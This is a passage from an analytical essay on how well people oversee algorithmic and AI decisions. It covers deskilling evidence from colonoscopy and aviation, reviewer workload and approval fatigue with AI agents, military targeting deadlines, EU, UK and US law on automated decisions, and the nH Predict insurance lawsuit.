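There was no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Data on how long each inspection took would have helped to settle this, but the researchers had none. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates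 had been partly luck.

Another reason for doubt is that endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If they had lost only their unaided skill, the rate with AI should not have fallen below that earlier rate. Either the patients had changed, or the endoscopists were looking less carefully whether or not they used AI, and the AI didn't make up for it.

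*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published criticisms, adds that the number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't fall, and calls this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the study recorded only about 90 advanced adenomas, and the confidence interval is consistent with a fall of nearly half.

Lack of practice probably didn't cause the decline. The endoscopists did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they still knew how to find adenomas, and "deskilling" is a misleading word for the decline.

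### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
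|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group got significantly worse after losing the AI, though the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to roughly 23%. These endoscopists gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case losing it would have had little effect. The inexperienced group was still learning, and improvement over the about 17 months between its first and third phases could hide a loss of skill.

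The two studies also differ in that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may therefore be temporary. In a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, the endoscopists kept using AI in some examinations, as the Polish ones did. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, their unaided detection didn't fall over three years, and those who had been good at it beforehand improved. The Japanese study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

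So two later studies failed to find the Polish decline, and nobody has shown that experienced doctors lose their skill for good.

### People who never learned

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had the assistant scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs.

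In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved fraction problems and some had AI help with the first 12. Once the help stopped, they solved fewer problems than the control group and gave up on more. (The first experiment may have exaggerated this, because people who couldn't do fractions at all were easier to screen out of the control group.)

Both experiments tested people almost immediately, so they don't establish a lasting loss, a limitation that *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes in such research generally. The design of AI help also matters, as well as the amount. The same paper describes a high-school mathematics trial in which unrestricted AI help lowered pupils' later unaided scores, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm.

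The evidence for longer periods is only observational. Scientific American mentions a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### What pilots forget

Airlines have worried about lost practice for longer than hospitals have. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls, although only two ever practised with the automation fully off.

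The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. None of them had recently practised navigating without the flight computer. When they had to, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and the average miss was 4,686 feet. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

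The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But its results fit those of a 1971 experiment, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their handling skills much better than their mental ones. Caseworkers and judges could be especially vulnerable to this kind of loss, because their work is almost entirely mental.

Pilots' manual flying skills need some practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did.

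### Does scheduled practice help?

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators wanted the practice. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the staff switched the process to manual.

When the machine is more accurate than an officer, having her practise by deciding claims alone leads to more errors. If she is right on 85% of ordinary claims and the machine on 95%, she will make ten more errors than the machine in every 100 claims. An agency can avoid most of these extra errors by having her record her own decision before she sees the machine's, then using the machine's decision unless she can name a fact that the machine lacks. She still gets the practice, and the agency loses only her time. The agency could also use old claims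 with known outcomes as a cheap simulator. But, as Bainbridge warned, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of investigating a problem.

The evidence that scheduled practice works is thin. The result for the 126 pilots is a correlation, and pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways. The Polish endoscopists did almost half of their examinations unaided, but their detection rate still fell. If the problem is attention, more practice may not fix it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

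People also need to be able to practise without getting into trouble. In *Manual Flight Operations*, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encourages airlines to promote flying by hand, and its European counterpart, EASA, makes similar non-mandatory recommendations. But according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid practising on real flights because they don't want to trigger alerts in the systems that monitor their flying. An officer who has to meet an error target has the same reason to let the machine decide.

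### Fourteen seconds per recommendation

Even a highly skilled officer needs time to review each recommendation. If a system sends her 2,000 in an eight-hour day, she has 14.4 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks.

Suppose a reviewer has to approve 2,000 machine recommendations a day, and a proper check takes 12 minutes. She can check 40 in an eight-hour day, which is 2% of the total. If the system is right 98% of the time, 40 of the recommendations are wrong, and 40 checks chosen at random would include about one of them. If good confidence figures let her pick recommendations that are ten times as likely as average to be wrong, her 40 checks would include about eight errors. If she catches 60% of those, she corrects about five, and the other 35 take effect with her approval.

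The agency would need 50 officers to check everything. That is expensive but possible, because some claims can wait while others are reviewed. But if each decision has to take effect within 14 seconds, even 500 officers could not complete a 12-minute check in time.

The two problems also call for different remedies. An agency with too many cases can hire people, check a sample or send fewer cases to the machine. When the problem is a deadline, someone has to judge whether the decision needs to be that fast.

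### Approving an agent's steps

An *AI agent* is software that carries out many steps towards a goal, such as looking up records, writing emails and changing files. Many agents prompt a person for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such agents are harder to oversee than systems that produce a single score.

A fraud score gives the officer one output about one claim to judge. To supervise an agent, she has to know what it has already done, what it plans to do next and what could follow from the step she is being asked to approve. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. She is also usually the person who wants the task finished, so each request for permission delays her own work. After many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell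 and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

A step can also look harmless by itself. Suppose an AI agent investigating fraud requests approval to look up a claimant's employer, then to draft a letter about her income, then to send it. An officer might reasonably approve each step and only afterwards realise that she has told the employer that the agency suspects the claimant of fraud.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result. If errors are unrelated, the agent finishes correctly only 37% of the time. A person who catches 60% of the wrong steps raises this to 67%. If fatigue cuts her catch rate to 10%, the success rate is about 40%, so her 100 approvals add less than four percentage points. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents can sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, but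 long tasks still make a tired reviewer less useful.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for approval less often and at better moments. An agency could let the agent read records freely, have it present related changes together, and require separate approval for anything hard to undo, such as sending the letter. Software can check whatever doesn't need judgement. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI.

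They also propose planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate will make operators distrust it. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and the agency plants errors in another 2%, the system seems only 96% accurate to the officer, who may start to overturn correct answers. Telling her straight afterwards which errors were tests should reduce this.

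Their broader claim, that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, goes further than the evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the field evidence as one contested observational study, experience from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. The argument about volume and fatigue doesn't depend on lasting skill loss, because even a person with perfect skills can't read 100 plans properly in an hour.

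### Military targeting

War combines high volume with short deadlines. The Straits Times reports that AI systems can greatly increase the number of potential targets, and that armies have cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds.

More targets mean more mistakes even if accuracy stays the same, and any mistaken target could be a family's home. A staff that identifies ten targets a day by hand and gets 5% of them wrong makes one mistake every two days on average. A system that proposes 200 a day with the same error rate makes ten a day.

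An officer with a few seconds has time to confirm that the target on the screen matches the one on the list, but not to look for evidence that the list is wrong. When Stanislav Petrov doubted his computers in 1983, he could ask the radar operators what they saw. Without a second source and the time to consult it, he would have had only his hunch that a real attack would be bigger.

The enemy sets some of these deadlines. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a slow human decision could kill everyone on board. But a strike on a building can usually wait an hour, so a commander who gives an officer 20 seconds to approve one has generally chosen that deadline. Bainbridge argued that industrial plants need a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and that engineers shouldn't build a plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of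 failure are unacceptable. By the same reasoning, an army that can't trust a system alone and can't give anyone time to check it shouldn't use it to choose targets.

In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

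Without a text, nobody can say what "involved" means. It could mean that an officer examines every target, that she has a few seconds to veto each one, or that a general approved the software last year. Even if a text required human approval, an army could easily comply in form only, because a log records that someone pressed a button but not whether she had a chance to think. Inspectors would have more to check if the text limited how many targets one officer may approve in an hour or required a second source of evidence, though armies may refuse to show such records to a rival.

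### Good enough to trust, not good enough to leave alone

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, argue that machines are dangerous when they are good enough for people to trust but not good enough to run unsupervised. People who work with a poor machine see it fail often and stay alert. With a nearly perfect machine, they stop paying attention, but this does little harm because it makes so few errors. People also relax with a machine between these extremes, but it still makes serious errors.

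In the simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter's accuracy drops suddenly from 100% to about 90% when checking stops being worth her effort, and it recovers only as the machine approaches perfection. Real people's attention probably fades more gradually.

Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, except in special circumstances, organisations should use such tools for high-stakes decisions only if the tool is significantly better than people at the decision, or at a distinct part of it. Where it is, they would generally give the machine that part and let people do the rest, instead of having a person check the machine's work. This resembles deferral and has the advantage of keeping people in practice at the part they are responsible for.

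A machine can become "better than people" simply because people have lost practice. If officers who rarely decide claims alone slip from 85% accuracy to 75%, a machine that is right 80% of the time will outperform them without having improved. An agency should therefore compare the machine with what its officers could do before automation, or with a fixed level of performance.

Forecasting shows how quickly a machine can move through the dangerous range. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). A separate comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026), found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, whereas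 the gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

Someone who is only as accurate as the machine gains nothing on average by overruling it whenever she disagrees. She can still improve the forecast if she knows a fact the machine lacks, or if she makes her own forecast and someone averages the two. But making her own forecast means doing the whole job, and a forecaster who only approves the machine's answers would soon be worse at forecasting than the professionals in the comparison.

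Forecasters also find out whether they were right, so an organisation could notice when its people no longer improve on the machine. A welfare agency often can't tell, so it might spend three years training officers to correct a system that outperforms them after one, and keep paying them even though their corrections make its decisions worse. If it keeps them for emergencies, it needs to pay for their practice as well as their salaries, because approving the machine's decisions won't maintain their skills.

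### When the rule is in the software

Courts may lose the skill to apply a rule and also the ability to change it, which Crootof calls *technological-legal lock-in*. In common law systems, judges develop the law by deciding cases and can adapt old rules to new circumstances. Crootof argues that translating rules into algorithms gives them a new kind of permanence. The common law already changes slowly, and she fears that hybrid courts would make it stagnate and erode judges' legitimacy.

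Suppose software recommends eviction whenever a tenant owes two months' rent. A judge refuses to evict a woman who fell behind because the welfare agency wrongly suspended her housing support. In an ordinary court, the judge's reasons could persuade other judges, and an appeal court could turn them into a rule. If the software stays the same, the next tenant in her position gets the same recommendation, and her judge has to notice the problem again. In a tiered court, that tenant might not see a judge unless she appeals.

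Software can also be easier to change than case law, since one update could reach every court overnight. Lock-in therefore depends partly on who may order an update and whether anyone notices that the rule needs one. Updates also create the risk that a supplier changes how courts apply the law without any judge deciding to.

Crootof thinks there is limited time to design these systems well before their structure settles. A court could use that time to require judges to record why they depart from a recommendation, and to review the rule behind it once several judges give the same reason. It could also give each coded rule an expiry date, so that judges must approve it again before the software can keep applying it.

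## What does the law ask of the person who decides, and who answers for mistakes?

Most of the main laws on machine advice require a person to take part in the decision. They place that duty on the organisation that uses the machine or the company that supplies it. The person who decides appears mainly as someone whom others must train and inform. The laws don't set a minimum time per case or make coded rules expire.

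### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Where the exception rests on contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

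A welfare agency would normally need a law authorising automation before it could let its system suspend claims alone. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what such a law could cover. But the restriction applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seems the agency could easily avoid it by having an officer sign each suspension.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, partly closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients made the actual decisions.

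The Court held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which SCHUFA did by computer without human involvement. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the effect was significant. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it.

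The Court also considered who has the information needed to explain a score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it scored people. The bank might have to, but it generally doesn't know how the scoring works, so it couldn't give the applicant the explanation she had a right to.

The Court didn't settle how much a human has to do, and it gave no figure for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants would presumably count as relying strongly on the score, and one that interviews them all and refuses 60 probably wouldn't. But a careful officer who nearly always agrees with an accurate score would look much like the first bank. The ruling is also harder to apply to an agency that produces its own scores, because it can explain them.

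In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital law. The campaign group European Digital Rights, or EDRi (2026), objected that the change would make Article 22 weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states dropped the change from their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They were still revising the package in late May, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows, and the old wording of Article 22 remained in force.

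### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (paragraph 1). These systems include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). It should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting (paragraph 3). The supplier can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the user organisation to carry out.

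Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | The person must be able to | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The officer knows that the score ignores letters from claimants |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a high score may sway her |
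| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 30 means fraud in 30 of 100 such claims |
| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can pay the claim anyway |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt suspensions when the scores look wrong |

Clause (d) gives the officer the final say, and the other clauses partly equip her to use it. But doing what clauses (a) and (b) describe is hard. Most people in Schlicker and colleagues' test didn't notice that their AI was failing, and planted errors misled even doctors with training in AI. Even if a supplier provides an excellent manual and a clear warning about automation bias, the officer might still sign whatever the AI recommends.

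The overseer also needs time, which Article 14 doesn't mention. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but the Act sets no minimum. Whether an organisation that gives an officer ten seconds per claim meets this requirement will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "support".

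Paragraph 5 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them misses 40% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will approve only 16% of false matches, but the figure could be as high as 40% if the same resemblances fool them both. The two-person check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although these are some of the settings in which a false match does the most harm.

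None of these duties for high-risk systems binds anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The 2027 date applies to systems in listed fields such as welfare, hiring and justice, and the 2028 date to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers had separated the AI Act amendments from the rest of the Digital Omnibus to extend the deadline in time (Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, 2026), and Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

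### Britain, Wisconsin and Arizona

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses the question the SCHUFA ruling left open. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't say how much involvement is meaningful, but ministers can make regulations about particular kinds of case. The officer with ten seconds and no file would surely not count as meaningfully involved under any sensible version of the test.

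Failing it has milder consequences than in the EU. Except where a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the Act generally allows organisations to automate significant decisions if they tell the person and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A British agency therefore has less reason to have someone sign off decisions for show, because it can admit that they are automated. But claimants lose the general protection against automated decisions and have to ask for a human afterwards, which many people with a good case never do, as the earlier appeal figures showed.

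In the United States, the best-known ruling is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and gave him six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that this denied him due process, partly because the company kept its method secret and he couldn't challenge the score.

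The court ruled against him. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They can use it to help answer other questions, such as whether a person could live safely under supervision outside prison, as long as it doesn't determine the answer. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must include warnings for judges, among other things that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest it may overstate the risk for minority defendants.

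These limits may achieve little. A judge who has anchored on a high score may sincerely believe that her reasons are independent of it when they are not. She learns from the warnings that the score may be wrong, but not in which cases.

Some American states' rules for health insurers put duties on a particular person. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a claim individually before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity and lets only a licensed professional make that judgement.

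These laws would presumably forbid the practice alleged in a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that, according to the complaint, Cigna's system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. It is less clear what Arizona's law requires of a doctor who opens each file for a minute and agrees with the software, because the word "solely" raises the same problem here as in Article 22.

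### Do these laws assume too much of people?

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment described earlier with Chen, thinks most such laws rest on a mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidelines. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine. The others emphasise that officials keep their discretion, or require officials' input to be meaningful.

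Green objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting a machine's errors or correcting its biases. Green also argues that if the safeguard doesn't work, its main effect is to make a bad system look acceptable. Agencies can then buy tools they would otherwise have had to reject, and shift the blame for errors onto low-level staff.

He proposes moving the main check from the officer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use any algorithm for the decision, and show evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. It would then publish the justification, and couldn't use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process. For a fraud score, the agency might have to run a trial like the one in Dane County.

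The evidence supports Green's first objection for the average decision-maker, but there are exceptions, such as the best tenth of bail judges and probably Allegheny County's call workers. That is a reason to find out where human oversight works before making it a general legal safeguard.

Green's burden of proof is also one-sided. An agency without good evidence for an algorithm must leave the decision to unaided officials, who never have to pass a similar test. New York's bail judges might well have failed such a test. A fairer rule would compare both options and choose the better one. Public approval may also protect some people poorly, since voters might approve a harsh system for benefit claimants.

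Nor can institutional review replace a person who looks at individual cases. A committee that approves a fraud score in January can't know that in June a claimant will receive a loan from her sister that looks like hidden income. Somebody has to be able to read her letter and change the decision. Green doesn't want to abandon human oversight either. The two kinds of review have different jobs, because the institution can reject a bad tool and give the officer enough time, while the officer can deal with facts that nobody foresaw. Some of the other purposes of a human in the loop, such as giving reasons, don't depend on catching errors at all. (Whether people have a moral right to a human decision is a separate question.)

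### Blaming the person who signs

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and either knew what she was doing or was in a position to find out.

Suppose a welfare officer signs the suspension of an honest tenant's payment. If she had ten seconds and no file, she had little control and no way to discover the error, and it would be unfair to blame her much. If she had an hour and the file but never opened it, her ignorance is her own fault. If she read everything but the tenant's letter had been lost in the post, she had control but couldn't have known. The hardest case is an officer who reads the letter, believes it, and signs anyway because overrides count against her at her next appraisal. The pressure partly excuses her, but she knows what she is doing and could have refused.

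The same test applies to people who never see the claim. A manager who sets a target of ten seconds per case has a lot of control and can easily foresee that nobody will read the files. His responsibility doesn't excuse an officer who knowingly suspends an honest tenant's claim, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the event. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technological system and the people behind it, at the expense of an operator who had only limited control.

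One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light indicated it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water. A presidential commission called their actions the main factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, though it also blamed their training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room.

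Elish's cases show that this happens, but not how often, and an operator in a crumple zone isn't necessarily blameless. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators also criticised Uber for its weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. The driver's inattention was a fault, but Bainbridge would have predicted it of someone watching a machine that rarely fails.

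### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for people to be in control of such systems. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. *Tracing* means that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

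By this standard, a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. A system could meet the standard without any officer seeing individual claims, if it reliably paid honest tenants and a well-informed official answered for it. But if a system suspends people for deposits they have already explained, it fails the tracking condition unless somebody corrects it, and an officer who signs without reading the file doesn't correct it.

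Tracing responsibility for a mistake can fail because knowledge is scattered. The supplier may know how often the system errs, the manager knows the target, and the officer knows the claimant, but perhaps nobody knows all three. An agency could deal with this by naming one official who approves the threshold, receives the error figures and has the power to switch the system off. It would be fairer to blame that official than the officer.

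Tracking raises the question of whose reasons count. An insurer might want shorter hospital stays, and a tool that delivers them would respond very well to the insurer's reasons, but the patient would not call that moral control. A machine therefore doesn't meet the tracking condition just by doing what its owner wants, and people will disagree about which reasons are relevant.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

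A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American provider of private Medicare plans, depends on whether doctors or a machine made the coverage decisions. Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in 2023.

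The plaintiffs allege that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors. The program estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises further allegations that staff had to follow the estimate or risk losing their jobs, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended. The plaintiffs also allege that when patients won an appeal, the company promptly issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that reached court.

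UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. The company says coordinators can approve care, but only a medical director can deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, a medical director reviews the case individually, applies Medicare's criteria and decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators have used the program to plan for patients' discharge, for example by arranging help at home.

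Coordinators also use the program's estimate to help set the date of their next review of whether a patient still needs care. Even if the rest of the company's account is true and a doctor decides independently, the doctor decides only the cases that coordinators send, and only when they send them. If a coordinator reviews a patient on the day the program predicted she would leave, the estimate has already influenced when she could lose her cover. The company says coordinators use their own clinical judgement in setting these dates.

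How freely coordinators can depart from the program's prediction depends on how managers measure them. Healthcare Finance News reports that the lawsuit cites an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which described a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could let one patient stay longer, but only if another left early.

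No court has found that any of this happened. In the 2025 ruling, the judge had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether the case could continue. He dismissed five of the seven claims because, for these plans, federal Medicare law overrides state law, including three states' insurance statutes. For the same reason, Arizona's new rule would presumably not protect patients on these plans. Federal rules, however, require insurers to consider each patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes.

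The two surviving claims depend on a sentence in the company's insurance documents saying that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care. If a program made them instead, the company may have broken its contract. This protection is fragile because an insurer could avoid such claims in future by deleting the sentence.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and how it oversaw the program. The *Order* (2026) doesn't require the company to produce the source code, and it leaves the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage for later. Excluding the code makes sense in a dispute about who decided, because the code can't show whether a coordinator felt free to disagree with nH Predict.

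The order also cites a Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's rate of denying claims for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the company brought in naviHealth's reviewers and the program at the same time, so we can't tell from the rise which of them caused it.

The most quoted figure in the case is a "90% error rate", which comes from the lawsuit's claim that patients won about 90% of appeals. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is a poor estimate of the overall error rate.

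HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a federal review of requests for admission to skilled nursing homes in June 2024, provides better data. According to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care, the 19 insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. So the insurers reversed about 17 of every 100 denials. The number of wrong denials could be much higher, depending on how many of the 82 that nobody appealed were wrong.

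naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal, the American Hospital Association, or AHA, reports. These figures are weak evidence against the program, though. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse admissions and that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023. If that is right, people produced these denials without it, and a rule that a doctor must sign wouldn't have prevented them.

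By August 2026 the court had still not decided whether the patients could sue as a group. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of the harm is the extra amount people paid for a plan that promised human review. The most useful evidence of who decided might be the cases of patients who recovered more slowly than the program predicted. If their cover usually ended near the predicted date anyway, the signatures would be weak evidence that a person had made the decision. If it usually continued until they were well enough to leave, the company's account would seem much more credible.

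### How jurors blame doctors

A doctor who disagrees with a machine also has to think about a possible lawsuit. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. In different versions of the case, an AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice.

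When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had followed it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. Participants seemed to care both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI. A doctor is therefore safest giving standard care that the AI recommends, so she has little reason to do otherwise when she has noticed something unusual about a patient.

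In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had 1,334 adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When the radiologist worked without AI, about 56% of those who read the brain-bleed case thought he had failed in his duty. The figure was about 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and about 73% when the AI had flagged it and he had disagreed.

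Some of that extra blame is reasonable, since a flag is a good reason to look again. But jurors see only the dismissed flag that was right. Suppose a system flags 100 scans and five show a real bleed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 89 flags and wrongly dismisses one has done useful work, but the lawsuit will be about the missed bleed. When the researchers told participants how often the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed fell to about half.

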